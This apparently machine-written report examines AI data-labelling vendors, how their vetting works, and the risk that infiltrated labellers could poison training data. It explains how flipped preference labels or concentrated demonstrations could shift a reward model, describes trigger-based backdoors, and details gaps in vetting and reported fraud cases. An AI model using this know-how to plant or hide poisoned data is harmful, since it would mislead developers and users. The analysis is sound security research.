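# Human data-labelling platforms and the risk of hostile influence on AI training data

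## How human judgements become training data, and who supplies them

Data labelling is the paid work of rating, correcting or writing the material that companies use to train and test AI models. Labellers are mostly remote contractors, and many are now programmers, doctors or lawyers. Vendors such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI recruit labellers and sell their work to AI developers. The Next Web's *A 23-year-old’s AI startup wants a $20bn valuation* names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among Mercor's customers.

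Vendors hire labellers quickly, in large numbers and across many countries. This raises the security question of whether a government or another organised group could place its own people among the labellers, or gain influence over a vendor, and so change at low cost how a widely used model answers. There is no publicly confirmed case of a state altering a model this way. The risk depends partly on how hard it is to get hired, and partly on how much one labeller, or fifty, can change a model's answers. Judging the second factor requires some knowledge of what labellers submit and what developers do with it.

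### From the order to the training set

An order for training data usually starts with something a model does badly. Huxiu's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026), which draws on a podcast interview with Garrett Lord, chief executive of the vendor Handshake, describes a developer whose AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) cannot handle a certain kind of oil and gas work. Public text is of little help because, while programmers leave their code and discussions online, petroleum engineers seldom write down how they combine well data, old files and specialist software to decide what to do next. Handshake therefore looks for people who have done the job. They help it rebuild the working environment, including its files and software, and design tasks with checkable results and a scoring scheme.

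The vendor also splits the order into pieces small enough for one person to do. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture investor, says another vendor, Invisible Technologies, follows the same sequence: it breaks down the task, finds and trains labellers, controls quality and delivers the finished dataset. The sequence also includes vetting, which is any check on a labeller's identity, skill, location, background or interests, before or during the work. At Mercor, vetting includes an interview with an AI system and an identity check. Mercor also handles the contract and the pay, so the developer buys work from people it did not hire.

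A labeller then completes tasks in an online tool and submits them. A reviewer, who may be a more senior labeller or a member of the vendor's staff, accepts each item, corrects it or sends it back. Vendors often add two mechanical checks, gold questions and redundancy. A gold question is a task with a known answer, which the vendor mixes into ordinary work to test the labeller. Redundancy means giving the same task to several labellers and combining their answers. It suits short judgements, where a vendor can count votes, better than a ten-page legal analysis, which two honest lawyers would write differently. Software now does part of the reviewing too. At the vendor Snorkel AI, experts devise the tasks and grading criteria while AI carries out much of the quality control, according to Reuters' *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*.

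The accepted items go to the developer in batches. The developer may filter them again. It then mixes them with data from other vendors and its own staff, and trains on the result.

### Preference comparisons and the reward model

A preference comparison consists only of a question, two model answers and a labeller's choice of the better one. Contrary Research gives the example of physicians who read competing lines of diagnostic reasoning and mark the one that shows better clinical judgement.

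Developers use these records to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts which answers people prefer. It takes a question and an answer and returns one number, the score. Training rests on the assumption that the difference between two scores fixes the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

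This is the logistic function of a − b, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. Equal scores give 50%. Scores of 2 and 1 give 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%, and so do scores of 12 and 11, because only the difference matters.

Training shifts the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices more probable, and the shift is larger when the model gave the recorded choice a lower probability. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the model gives a 73% probability that the labeller will pick A. When the labeller does pick A, training raises A's score and lowers B's in proportion to the remaining 0.27. One full-sized step moves the scores to 2.27 and 0.73, and the probability for A rises to 82%. If the label is flipped to record B as the better answer, the model had given that outcome only 27%, so training shifts the scores in the wrong direction in proportion to 0.73, or 2.7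 times as far. The same full-sized step then moves the scores to 1.27 and 1.73, and the probability for A drops to 39%.

Real training takes far smaller steps and averages over many comparisons, so scattered false labels have a limited effect. If honest labellers choose A 73% of the time and someone flips one record in ten at random, A's share falls to about 68%. The gap between the scores then settles near 0.78 instead of 1, and A still scores higher. But a group that supplied most of the comparisons on a single subject could reverse the order of the scores on that subject and leave the rest of the reward model unchanged.

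The reward model then takes the labellers' place. The developer has the main model write answers to many questions, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the main model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A labeller's choice therefore affects the main model indirectly, through scores on answers that the labeller never saw.

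### Demonstrations and rubrics

A demonstration is an ideal answer that a labeller writes for the model to imitate. The developer adjusts the model to make each next word of the demonstration more probable, a method called supervised fine-tuning. Contrary Research describes demonstrations ranging from legal analyses and financial models by specialists to summaries and everyday conversation by people without credentials. A labeller who writes a demonstration decides on the facts, the tone, the sources and what to leave out, and so has more freedom than one who chooses between existing answers in a comparison.

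A rubric is a written list of criteria that a person or, more often, another model uses to score answers to a task. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might award points for asking how long the pain has lasted, naming a heart attack as a possible cause and telling the user to call an ambulance. An answer that meets two of the three criteria earns partial credit. The developer can use the total as the reward in training, much as it would use a reward model's score.

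A rubric allows one person's judgement to be applied many times. According to Contrary Research, the first version of APEX, a benchmark that Mercor launched in October 2025, had 200 professional tasks with an average of 29 criteria each, which about 100 experts helped to write. Benchmarks test models rather than train them, but developers can use the same kind of rubric for training. If a model attempts a task with 29 criteria 1,000 times, the grader makes 29,000 assessments from a list that somebody wrote once. Some criteria also matter more than others. In ACE, Mercor's benchmark of consumer tasks, an answer must meet a "hurdle" criterion before it can earn any further reward, so a mistake in that criterion would affect all the others.

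Written criteria are easier to defend than preference comparisons because a reviewer can read a criterion and object to it. With a false comparison, the reviewer sees only a choice that a careful person might also have made.

### Why a small set can count for much

Web text still makes up most of a language model's training data. From it the model gets its vocabulary, its facts and the ability to continue almost any kind of document. Human data comes afterwards and is used more narrowly, to teach the model which of the many possible continuations to produce when a user asks for something, so every item bears directly on the behaviour that users see.

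A labeller can also supply a much larger share of a training set than someone who writes the same number of web pages. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer trains a model on two billion web pages and then on 20,000 demonstrations. A labeller who writes 20 of the demonstrations supplies 0.1% of that set, while 20 web pages make up one hundred-millionth of the web text, a share 100,000 times smaller. Only experiments can show how closely a contributor's share of the data is related to their effect on the model.

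The difference is probably sharpest in specialised fields. Kannegieter argues in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that expert datasets are one large reason why models kept improving after developers had scraped most of the web, because models still do poorly in fields with little training data. Developers buy expert work for the subjects on which little other data is available. There would therefore be less correct text to outweigh a false statement in such a dataset, and fewer reviewers would be able to recognise it as false.

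### Poisoning, backdoors and bias

Data poisoning means deliberately placing false or loaded items in training data to change a model's behaviour. For example, a labeller could poison the data by writing twenty demonstrations of financial advice that all recommend the same worthless fund.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A coding model with a backdoor might normally write sound programs but leave out a password check when a user mentions a certain company's name. Ordinary testing is likely to miss this because testers do not know which name to type.

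Systematic bias is a slant that appears across ordinary questions on a subject, without a trigger. For example, a model might treat one country's claim in a border dispute as settled fact, whoever asks the question and however it is worded. Testers can find such a slant by asking about the dispute, but they cannot tell from the answers where it came from. A biased model is weak evidence of poisoning, because honest labellers who happen to share an opinion can produce the same slant as an organised group, and so can the web text used in training.

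### The vendors in late 2026

For years data labelling meant small, cheap tasks such as sorting product images or transcribing audio. The best-known marketplace for these tasks, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, opened in 2005 and paid a few cents a task. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) cites Amazon documentation that put the workforce at more than 500,000 people in 190 countries. Mechanical Turk closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to a notice on the service (Amazon Mechanical Turk, 2026). Demand had moved to legal review, medical reasoning, doctoral-level science and the checking of difficult code, the fields listed in ZDNet Korea's *AI가 일자리 뺏는다더니…의사·변호사 몸값 더 뛰었다, 왜?*. Contrary Research reports that Mercor's experts earned an average of $85 an hour in October 2025. Mercor's chief executive expects the range of subjects to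 widen further. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) counts more than 800 occupations in the United States, each with work on which nobody has yet evaluated a model.

Most published figures on the vendors come from the vendors themselves. NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* repeats revenue claims that Foody posted on X, and Scale AI (2026) described its own customers in a press release. For micro1, a smaller rival, Cadena 3's *Micro1, la startup de datos de IA, alcanza un impresionante rendimiento* gives revenue, and Báo Mới's *Chàng trai Mỹ gốc Iran sở hữu startup AI 4 tỷ USD* repeats Forbes's list of customers. Livemint's *Scale AI layoffs* cites a Forbes projection for Scale AI. A dash means that no usable figure was found.

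| Vendor | People in its network | Revenue | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | Over 5 million (company claim, Foody) | $3 billion a year, gross, at the latest monthly rate (company claim, NDTV) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (The Next Web) |
| Surge AI, which recruits through DataAnnotation | About 1 million (Contrary Research) | $1.2 billion in 2024 (Contrary Research) | Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic (Contrary Research) |
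| Scale AI, which recruits through Outlier | – | About $870 million in 2024 (Contrary Research); over $1 billion projected for 2026 (Livemint) | AI developers, the US Department of War, BP, Mayo Clinic (company claim, Scale AI) |
| Turing | Over 3 million software developers (Contrary Research) | About $300 million a year, around early 2025 (Contrary Research) | OpenAI (Contrary Research) |
| Handshake | 30 million users of its careers network (Huxiu) | About $1 billion, gross, from AI work (company claim, Huxiu) | AI developers |
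| micro1 | – | $500 million a year, gross, in August 2026 (Cadena 3) | AI developers, Microsoft, Amazon, the robot maker 1X (Báo Mới) |
| Toloka, which recruits through Mindrift | – | – | Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic, Shopify, poolside |

Gross revenue is everything customers pay, and Mercor passes 60 to 70% of it on to contractors. Handshake pays out a similar share. The Next Web estimates that the $2 billion a year Mercor claimed in July 2026 left the company with $600 million to $800 million. Mercor's annual figures are also extrapolated from a single good month. Foody reported $250 million in gross sales for the latest month, or $3 billion a year at that rate, but Mercor has not yet taken in that much in a year. Sacra (2026), a firm that researches private companies, puts Mercor's actual gross revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million. That is still about 70% more than in all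 of 2025, so the growth looks real.

Several developers buy from the same few vendors. Google and Anthropic are customers of both Mercor and Surge AI, and OpenAI has bought from Mercor, Scale AI and Turing. Developers can also switch vendors quickly. After Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, OpenAI and Google cut ties with it, and their orders went to its rivals, which had to find workers to fill them.

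The number of people doing the work is harder to establish than the revenue. Foody writes of more than five million experts "getting paid", while Contrary Research reports just over 30,000 active contractors in October 2025, with India the largest source and the United States second. The payments suggest that the larger figure is closer to a count of registrations. Contractors' share of $250 million a month would be $150 million to $175 million. Split among five million people, that is roughly $30 to $35 each per month, less than half an hour's pay at the average 2025 rate. In October 2025 Mercor paid out about $1.5 million a day, or about $1,500 a month for each of its 30,000 active contractors. If individual earnings have stayed at that level, the current payments would cover 100,000 people or slightly more.

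That rough estimate gives an idea of how large the task of supervision is. Mercor had about 400 employees in 2026. Surge AI had about 110 employees in 2025 and a network of a million labellers.

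## How the platforms recruit and check labellers under time pressure

A vendor has so few employees for so many labellers that it has to leave much of its vetting to software and outside checking firms. Mercor's procedure is the best documented, because it publishes help pages for its contractors and several reporters have followed people through the process. The fullest account is Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature that The Verge published with New York Magazine. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 labellers, most of whom asked for pseudonyms.

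### Mercor's hiring, step by step

People reach Mercor through adverts or through someone they know. A former freelance journalist whom Dzieza calls Katya clicked on a LinkedIn advert for copywriting jobs that started at $45 an hour. A company called Crossing Hurdles had posted it, and the link took her to Mercor. Mercor also pays a referral bonus, which was $250 according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint in January 2026, and several hundred dollars according to Dzieza. Some people promoted Mercor so aggressively for the bonus that several Reddit forums banned any mention of the company. Because referral is an ordinary way to hire, several members of one group could use it to join a platform together without looking unusual.

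An applicant opens an account with an email address, uploads a résumé and takes one or more assessments. Mercor's glossary lists AI interviews, multiple-choice quizzes and written submissions as types of assessment. The interview began in 2023 as a 20-minute structured video assessment, according to Contrary Research. For her interview, Katya turned on her webcam and spoke to a male voice called Melvin, which asked specific questions about her résumé. Mercor told the Wall Street Journal that it requires a small percentage of applicants to share their screens and show their work.

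Mercor can reuse the results of a person's interviews and assessments for later jobs. Under its Instant Work Offers scheme, the matching system uses these results to mark people as prequalified, and a hiring manager can make an offer on that basis.

Katya's first offer came by email a few weeks after the interview. To accept it, she had to sign a contract, submit to a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. Dzieza describes no conversation with a human recruiter before that point. Laura Kittel, an academic who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, objected to the intellectual-property terms in her contract and tried to change them, but Melvin replied by email that she could not.

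Mercor's *Project onboarding* lists the remaining steps in their current order. New contractors sign the terms of work, fill in a tax form, complete the background check and verify their identity. Some projects also check work authorisation or a phone number. Mercor states that nobody may start work or log hours before clearing the background check.

Mercor uses an outside company, Persona, to verify applicants' identities. According to Mercor's *ID Verification*, applicants photograph a passport, national identity card or driving licence, then record a short selfie video while turning their head from side to side. Persona works out the applicant's country from their internet connection. Most verifications finish within moments, and the rest can take up to one business day. Mercor usually requires a new verification with each new offer.

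The background check takes longer, usually five to seven business days. Two other companies, Certn and Zinc, run it. Mercor asks for every address at which the person has lived in the past seven years, and the firms search criminal records in the countries concerned. Depending on the place and the role, they may also check civil lawsuits, news coverage and watchlists for terrorism and money laundering. For jobs in finance and law, Mercor adds sanctions lists and records of professional discipline. If someone fails, Mercor withdraws the offer.

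Mercor's pages differ on what its background check covers. The identity-verification page describes it as a check of employment and education history, but the background-check policy lists criminal, legal and media searches and no procedure for confirming a degree or a former job. This matters because Mercor sells its customers professional expertise. It may confirm credentials at some other stage, but based on these pages alone, it could be accepting someone as a chemist on little more than a résumé and a good interview.

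After these steps the labeller joins a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Katya found hundreds of people there already working on demonstrations and rubrics. Her managers called the developer only "the client".

### What each check can establish

The steps answer different questions, and most of the answers hold only for the moment of the check.

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
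|---|---|---|
| AI interview and assessments | Someone answered questions about the field well enough to pass | Whether the degrees and past jobs are real |
| Identity document and selfie video | A person who matched the document was present at the time of the offer | Who does the work later |
| Country of the internet connection | Where the connection appears to come from | Where the person is |
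| Background check | The firms found nothing disqualifying in the records they searched | Loyalties, other paymasters, and conduct that left no record |
| Monitoring software | Activity on a computer while the timer runs, with samples of the screen | Who is typing, what happens off the clock, and why the labeller chose an answer |
| Review of finished work | The item satisfied a reviewer | A slant that the reviewer shares or does not notice |

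None of the steps Mercor describes tests a person's loyalty. A government security clearance investigates a person's foreign contacts, finances and family, and often takes months. Mercor's background check is meant to protect customers from fraud and misconduct, and resembles ordinary commercial screening, which looks for known criminals and people on official lists. A chemist who had agreed to slant certain answers for a government could answer every question in the process truthfully and still pass, if they had a real doctorate, a genuine passport and no criminal record.

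Vendors also try to check that the person doing the work is still the person they hired. Requiring a new selfie with each offer makes it harder to pass an account to someone else, although people have got work under false identities despite similar checks. But a contract can last for months, and between offers Mercor relies mainly on a commercial monitoring product called Insightful. According to Mercor, the software tracks time, takes a few screenshots per hour and collects activity signals to confirm that the hours are real and the work is the contractor's own. Screenshots don't directly show who is at the computer.

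Mercor also uses the software to decide what to pay. It reviews time logs every week and says the usual reasons for deducting hours are idle time, unrelated activity on the screen, forbidden use of AI tools and signs that a person has billed two projects for the same time. A human reviewer checks the screenshots and logs before Mercor withholds any pay. A customer story marketing Insightful, published on People Managing People, describes the software's data as Mercor's main basis for payment and compliance decisions. The software would therefore flag little about someone who worked steadily and billed honestly, whatever their answers contained.

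Insightful also doesn't record work that labellers do with the timer off. A television producer whom Dzieza calls Chris was afraid of losing his place for being slow, so he switched the software off while he read instructions and kept working unpaid when a task ran over. A retail specialist, under similar pressure, turned it off and asked two chatbots for help. Both were trying to meet a target, not to harm a model, which suggests that tight time limits weaken the record that the monitoring is meant to provide.

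### Outlier, DataAnnotation and other vendors

*Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, an essay by a writer called circe, gives the most detailed account of joining Scale AI's platform Outlier. R, a friend of circe's, was studying mathematics and philosophy at a British university when he found Outlier through a web search for ways to earn money as a maths tutor. He went through two hours of unpaid onboarding and an hour-long webinar. Outlier then assigned him to mathematics projects with code names such as Cabbage Patch and Green Wizard.

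R wrote questions with a single final answer and looked for the first wrong line in the model's reasoning. He wrote the correct step, and the model tried again from there. It usually needed three or four corrections. Other mathematicians on the platform had to approve every question and answer, and about half of R's own tasks were reviews of their work. This review helps catch individual mistakes, but the reviewers came through the same recruitment process, and Outlier paid $25 an hour for reviewing, compared with $50 for writing. This is one student's experience, told by a friend, so it cannot establish what identity checks Scale AI runs.

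Dzieza reports more about how people leave DataAnnotation, Surge AI's platform, than about how they join. A Texan who had been teaching voice models to respond with suitable feeling logged in to find no tasks on his dashboard and a support button that no longer worked. He had lost the job, and he never found out why. This happens so often that labellers call it "the dash of death". Removing people without notice or explanation lets a vendor cut off a suspicious account quickly without revealing what gave a dishonest labeller away. But honest labellers get the same treatment, so an outsider cannot tell whether a removal had anything to do with security.

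Surge AI attracts real specialists. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, which draws on reporting by Fast Company, names Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who designs problems for Surge that he expects no model to solve for two years. The latest ChatGPT solved one in half an hour. His work is evidence of the skill available on the platform, but not of how Surge checked him.

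iMerit's *Onboarding*, from a smaller vendor, asks new labellers for a government identity document and proof of address. It also invites them to open calls with its human resources staff, six times a week. Proof of address ties a person to a place more firmly than an internet connection does, and the calls give staff a chance to hear from recruits directly. So the vendors do not all check the same things, and what is true of Mercor may not be true of its rivals.

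### A 1–2% acceptance rate and a 45-minute start

Mercor claims to accept 1 to 2% of applicants, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). This is at least compatible with other figures Mercor has given. It hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025. If each hire followed one successful application, that rate implies between 1.5 million and 3 million applications that year.

That volume also explains why software conducts the interviews. If every application included a 20-minute conversation, the interviews would take 500,000 to 1 million hours, a full year's work for 250 to 500 people. Gazetteer SF's *New troubles at Mercor* reports that the company had about 200 US employees in total in December 2025. Automated interviews cost little to repeat, so, as Dzieza points out, vendors have no incentive to limit how many they hold.

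A low acceptance rate is weaker evidence of strict screening when people can keep applying. Katya applied for dozens of jobs at Mercor and got three, a ratio that Dzieza does not consider unusual. If she applied for 36, for example, her success rate would be 8%. Even if each application had a 2% chance and the outcomes were independent, someone who applied 36 times would have a 52% chance of at least one offer. The rate also depends on how many places are open, so an applicant who fails to get a job may have been acceptable to Mercor but lost the place to someone who took it first.

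Mercor can move quickly once it has taken someone on, as Katya's second job shows. Mercor paused her first project two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor told everyone that it was over. Several days after that, at half past six on a Sunday evening, she received an email offering her a job evaluating conversations between chatbots and users. She had 45 minutes to sign the contract and join an onboarding call on Zoom. She accepted and worked until she could not stay awake.

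This case is weaker evidence of careless vetting than it first appears, because the 45 minutes measure how fast Mercor can move an existing worker to different data. Katya took weeks to join the platform, and Mercor had already interviewed her and asked her to undergo a background check for the first project. Under Mercor's current policy, a cleared check stays valid for five years and is reused for any new project that needs the same type. A new identity check normally takes moments, so 45 minutes would be enough to complete the required steps. However, Dzieza does not report whether Katya's first check had cleared, and Mercor's current rules may be newer than her experience.

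Most of the delay in taking on someone new comes before their first project. After that, they can switch subjects from one week to the next. A five-year check will not detect whether somebody approaches them in the second year.

### Shorter tasks and larger crews

Time pressure affects the work as well as the hiring. Almost every labeller Dzieza interviewed said that demands rose, time limits shrank and pay fell as a project went on. The retail specialist had to write requests for inventory dashboards that would make a model fail, which takes patience because models fail in unexpected places. Mercor cut her target from eight hours per task to five, and then to three and a half. On her third project, Katya had to do harder work in the same time as on her first, for $8 an hour less.

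A pseudonymous labeller told Bianet that on another project the workforce tripled while the time allowed for each task fell. The account comes from one person, and Bianet does not name the vendor. If the account is accurate, reviewers would have had more new labellers to assess and probably less time for each item.

The largest of these episodes, which several outlets covered independently, involved a Mercor project called Musen. Labellers watched short Instagram videos and tagged the people and products in them. Workers understood the customer to be Meta. The project paid $21 an hour, and more than 5,000 people worked on it at its peak, according to two workers quoted by Business Insider and cited in Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*. Managers had told contractors that the project would run until the end of 2025. One contractor in Futurism's *Short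 Changed* recalled being told repeatedly how happy the client was.

In early November, Mercor emailed Musen contractors that the project was ending because of "project scope changes". Business Insider reported that Mercor soon offered them places on a similar project, Nova, at $16 an hour, a 24% pay cut. Unnamed contractors separately told Forbes that Mercor had paused Musen at times and cut their promised hours in the weeks before it closed the Slack group.

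Lindsay, a graphic designer in her fifties, told Dzieza that Nova was exactly the same job. Thousands of people entered a new Slack workspace where Mercor had left only two channels. The help and support channels were gone, people could no longer message one another directly, and nobody could find a team leader. Some asked whether they had to retake all their assessments. One person emailed the support address, and for some reason the message went to everyone on the project, about a thousand people. They began replying to all.

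It is not clear from these reports how Mercor rechecked thousands of people for Nova. Under its current rules, they would generally need a new identity check but not a new background check. The more direct security problem was that a large group worked, or tried to work, for some time without a manager to answer questions. An honest labeller who could not get the instructions explained might make mistakes that a reviewer would have trouble telling from deliberate ones.

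Tagging videos is also simple, low-paid work, so Musen is weaker evidence of how Mercor runs a small project for physicians. Professional work pays much more. According to Dagens PS, Mercor advertises $110 to $250 an hour for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers, and states an average of $111. High pay should attract more qualified people, but it also gives others more reason to lie to get a place.

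### Why vendors hire ahead and check lightly

The time pressure starts with the developers. Dzieza describes a cycle that people across the industry recognised. After a developer orders chemistry data, for example, the vendor's chemists produce a batch, and work stops while the developer tests how the data affects the model. The developer may then ask for something slightly different. If the new instructions make each task take longer than the vendor priced for, the vendor cuts pay or pushes people to hurry. Or the developer may now need only organic chemists, or want biologists or another vendor instead.

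Only about half a dozen developers buy this data in bulk, and a single contract can be worth tens of millions of dollars, so vendors benefit from having labellers ready before an order arrives. Keeping them ready is cheap because they are independent contractors who get no paid leave, overtime or unemployment benefits. Having more labellers than the work requires also means that tasks are taken up quickly. Katya remembered that when a manager announced new tasks on Slack, everyone dropped what they were doing and went after them "like piranhas".

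Most of Mercor's contractors presumably also work part-time or in bursts. The company pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $133 each, or little more than an hour's work at the average rate of $111 an hour.

Such a schedule leaves little time for deeper checks. Mercor paused Katya's first project two days after she joined it, which is less time than a standard background check takes. If a vendor spent a month investigating every recruit, the developer might change its order or go to a rival before anyone started. Vendors could vet people in advance and keep them in reserve, as the five-year background check already partly does. But they would have to pay to investigate many people thoroughly who might never produce a usable item.

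The shortage varies by field. Dagens PS reports that Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, told Fast Company that developers want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply. Yet the company turns away nearly everyone who applies. This could happen if it has too many writers and too few of certain scientists and doctors. In that case, a vendor has most reason to accept a plausible candidate quickly in the narrow fields where few reviewers could recognise a false answer. This is an inference from the market, and no vendor has described its standards this way.

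Employment law may discourage supervision too. In the six months before Dzieza's feature, plaintiffs filed three class-action lawsuits against Mercor, arguing that the company controls its contractors so closely that it should treat them as employees. Scale AI and Surge AI have faced similar suits. A vendor that monitored its labellers more closely for security reasons might strengthen such claims against it.

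The secrecy around projects partly protects developers from targeted influence. Labellers usually cannot choose a developer because they see only a code name, and a project can end before they learn much about it. Someone trying to influence a particular company's model would have trouble knowing when they were working on it. But the secrecy is imperfect. Musen's labellers heard that they were working for Meta, although Mercor did not officially identify the client, and Sara Kubik, a lawyer who trains models for extra income, told the Wall Street Journal that one of her Mercor projects was for OpenAI.

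### The vendors' answers and the limits of the record

Mercor's background-check policy refers to the "highest global standards" and lists protecting client data, finances and legal interests as a purpose of the screening. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that time tracking also catches people who use AI to do the work, and that Mercor had caught some. On pay and hours, the spokesperson Heidi Hagberg told Dzieza that this is project-based contract work that can extend, pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job. Mercor called the information about Musen "inaccurate" but declined to say which details it disputed. *I Work in Hollywood*, a television worker's first-person account, quotes the company's line that contractors "choose when and how much to work", but her team leader told her in a midnight message not to rely on the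 work or expect anything from it.

Former employees have criticised Mercor's internal controls. One told Gazetteer SF that, until its October 2025 funding round, the company had no policies on expense authorisation, payments, human resources or, "honestly, legal". Another blamed a later data breach partly on a "culture of speed over security". Mercor also accused a young project manager of embezzlement after he sent his father and brother large sums as bonuses, and dismissed him. He declined to comment. A former employee said that the project needed computer scientists with doctorates, and that the manager had his father do most of the work because he knew no other expert. Hagberg said that the founders had not known that contractors were being paid through a consumer payment app and the sums recorded as bonuses. He added that Mercor had since expanded its teams and policies, as any fast-growing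 company must.

If the former employee's account is right, a manager could choose who worked on a developer's data without an open competition. The case concerns money, and nobody has alleged that the father harmed the data. It still matters for vetting because a project manager can ignore written rules for applicants unless someone else enforces them.

The accounts of Mercor's hiring steps are fairly reliable, because named people in the Wall Street Journal, pseudonymous ones in Dzieza's feature and Mercor's own pages agree on the interview, the contract and the monitoring. The evidence on how well these steps work is much weaker. Labellers risk dismissal if they discuss their projects, and they may not name the developer even to colleagues. On public forums, some replace their projects' code names with code names of their own. Those who do speak to reporters may have had worse experiences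 than average, and they seldom see what happens in review. Mercor's pages on identity and background checks do not give the number of people who fail them, and the press accounts rest on interviews and documents, not on an independent audit of the files.

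## Reported cases of false identities, fraud and suspected state-linked workers

Mercor does not publish how many people fail its checks, but reporters have described people who got past checks at Mercor and Scale AI. Most of these people seem to have wanted money. In the case closest to state infiltration, Mercor staff came to suspect that some of their best programmers worked for North Korea.

### Suspected North Korean workers at Mercor

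Forbes' *Mercor’s 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (15 April 2026) reports that Mercor employees suspected North Korean operatives of using stolen credentials to get past identity checks and work for the company. The problem began as early as November 2024 and continued until shortly before the article appeared. Forbes attributes the suspicion to "multiple sources". A fuller Croatian version, *S 22 godine osnovali startup i postali milijarderi*, attributes it to five former employees, but in the English text those five describe Mercor's security problems in general. Both versions rely on anonymous sources for the claim, and Forbes cites no court case or government finding.

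According to the Croatian version, Mercor staff called the suspected workers "NK" and considered them among the best at programming tasks. One source said they worked up to 80 hours a week and delivered exceptionally good code. Some allegedly worked on projects for American developers, including Anthropic. A trusted project lead with a lot of responsibility was one of the first to be suspected. Mercor's fraud-detection systems confirmed the suspicion, and the company fired the project lead.

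A former employee who reviewed video interviews saw one applicant in what looked like an office, with several people in the background wearing identical headphones. Another applicant's video showed the same scene from a different angle. The employee had expected applicants to be working from home.

The matching videos are good evidence that a group applied together while its members posed as unconnected individuals. They are weaker evidence of who the group was, because a commercial group doing labelling jobs under other people's names could produce similar videos. Fraud-detection software can show that a document is false or that a connection comes from an unexpected place, but it seldom shows which government, if any, receives the pay.

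The long hours fit a wage motive. At Mercor's average rate of $85 an hour in October 2025, working 80 hours a week for 50 weeks would earn $340,000. Good code also fits a wage motive, but someone planning to tamper with the data later would start by doing good work too, so the quality of the code is weak evidence of motive.

Mercor responded by testing several identity-verification systems and setting up an anti-fraud team. It now uses Persona and claims to have industry-leading detection. Forbes does not report when Mercor adopted Persona, so it is unclear whether the suspected workers got past the current checks or only earlier ones.

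Forbes does not report that anyone has traced a false item, slanted answer or strange behaviour in a model to these workers, or that anyone has re-examined their work. People at Mercor worried instead that the operatives could see which kinds of data AI companies value most, which the companies treat as a trade secret. There is fairly good evidence that a disguised group had access to the work, weaker evidence that a state was behind it, and no evidence that the group changed a model.

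### The manager on the Anthropic account

The same article describes a fraud by an employee whose identity was not in doubt. The project manager whom Mercor dismissed over bonuses to his father and brother was an early hire who led the Anthropic account, on which contractors produce training data for Claude models. Former employees told Forbes that he had recruited both relatives as "experts" and sent them hundreds of thousands of dollars. Two sources said Anthropic did not know about the incident, and Anthropic declined to comment. Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, said the company recovered the bonuses and customers lost no money.

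A new hire reported the bonuses in late December 2025. By then, it had emerged that contractors on several projects had received more than Mercor billed Anthropic for the work. A gap in the accounts therefore exposed the manager, rather than a check on who was producing the data. The accounts would have balanced if he had paid his relatives the normal rate and billed for their hours, as a manager who brought in people for political reasons could do.

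Mercor regularly recorded ordinary pay as bonuses, which also made these payments harder to notice. The founders denied knowing about the practice, but a former employee told Gazetteer SF that it began because the company had no payroll system for daily payouts, and that most early staff knew about it for much of 2025.

Managers in this role controlled budgets and hired the experts. Until October 2025, according to the Croatian version of the Forbes article, they also earned commissions of 5% in cash and a further 10% in equity on projects with profit margins above 30%. They therefore earned more when the work cost less, which gave them a reason to avoid slow or expensive checks on the people they hired. Mercor has since replaced the commissions with bonuses based on performance ratings, which removes the direct link to profit.

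### Spam on a Google project

Scale AI had trouble with large numbers of unqualified people on Bulba Experts, a programme that was supposed to use specialists to train Google's AI systems. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded it with what internal documents call spam: gibberish, incorrect information and reasoning written by a GPT model. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises the June 2025 investigation by Inc. magazine, which obtained the documents.

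A former manager in charge of reviewing submissions at Remotasks, one of Scale AI's platforms, told Inc. that there were no background checks. Google and other customers could ask for people with certain degrees, but nobody verified the degrees. The manager recalled that the team that assigned contributors once sent 800 spammers into a project, where they spammed every task. There were too few people to track them down. Many spammers got paid, and some came back after Scale AI caught them.

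The company's countermeasures were crude. Memos called for refusing or removing contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Blocking a country excludes its honest labellers and gives them a reason to work through an account registered elsewhere. Supervisors were also advised to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect ChatGPT text.

Scale AI's spokesperson said the story contained many inaccuracies and the documents showed "clear safeguards" to detect and remove spam before anything reached customers. The two accounts are partly compatible, since spam can flood a project without reaching the customer. Nobody has published figures on how much spam reached Google. Landymore wonders whether spam could explain mistakes in Google's AI search summaries, but he offers no evidence of a link, and the summaries can go wrong for many other reasons.

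The spammers' unrelated mistakes would partly cancel out in training, so the greater danger may be to the review process. A reviewer who spends the day deleting gibberish has less time to check a fluent answer for a single false claim, and a filter for machine-written text would not catch that answer if a person had written it. The events are more than two years old, and the programme's failures may not reflect how Scale AI works today.

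### Accounts for sale and for rent

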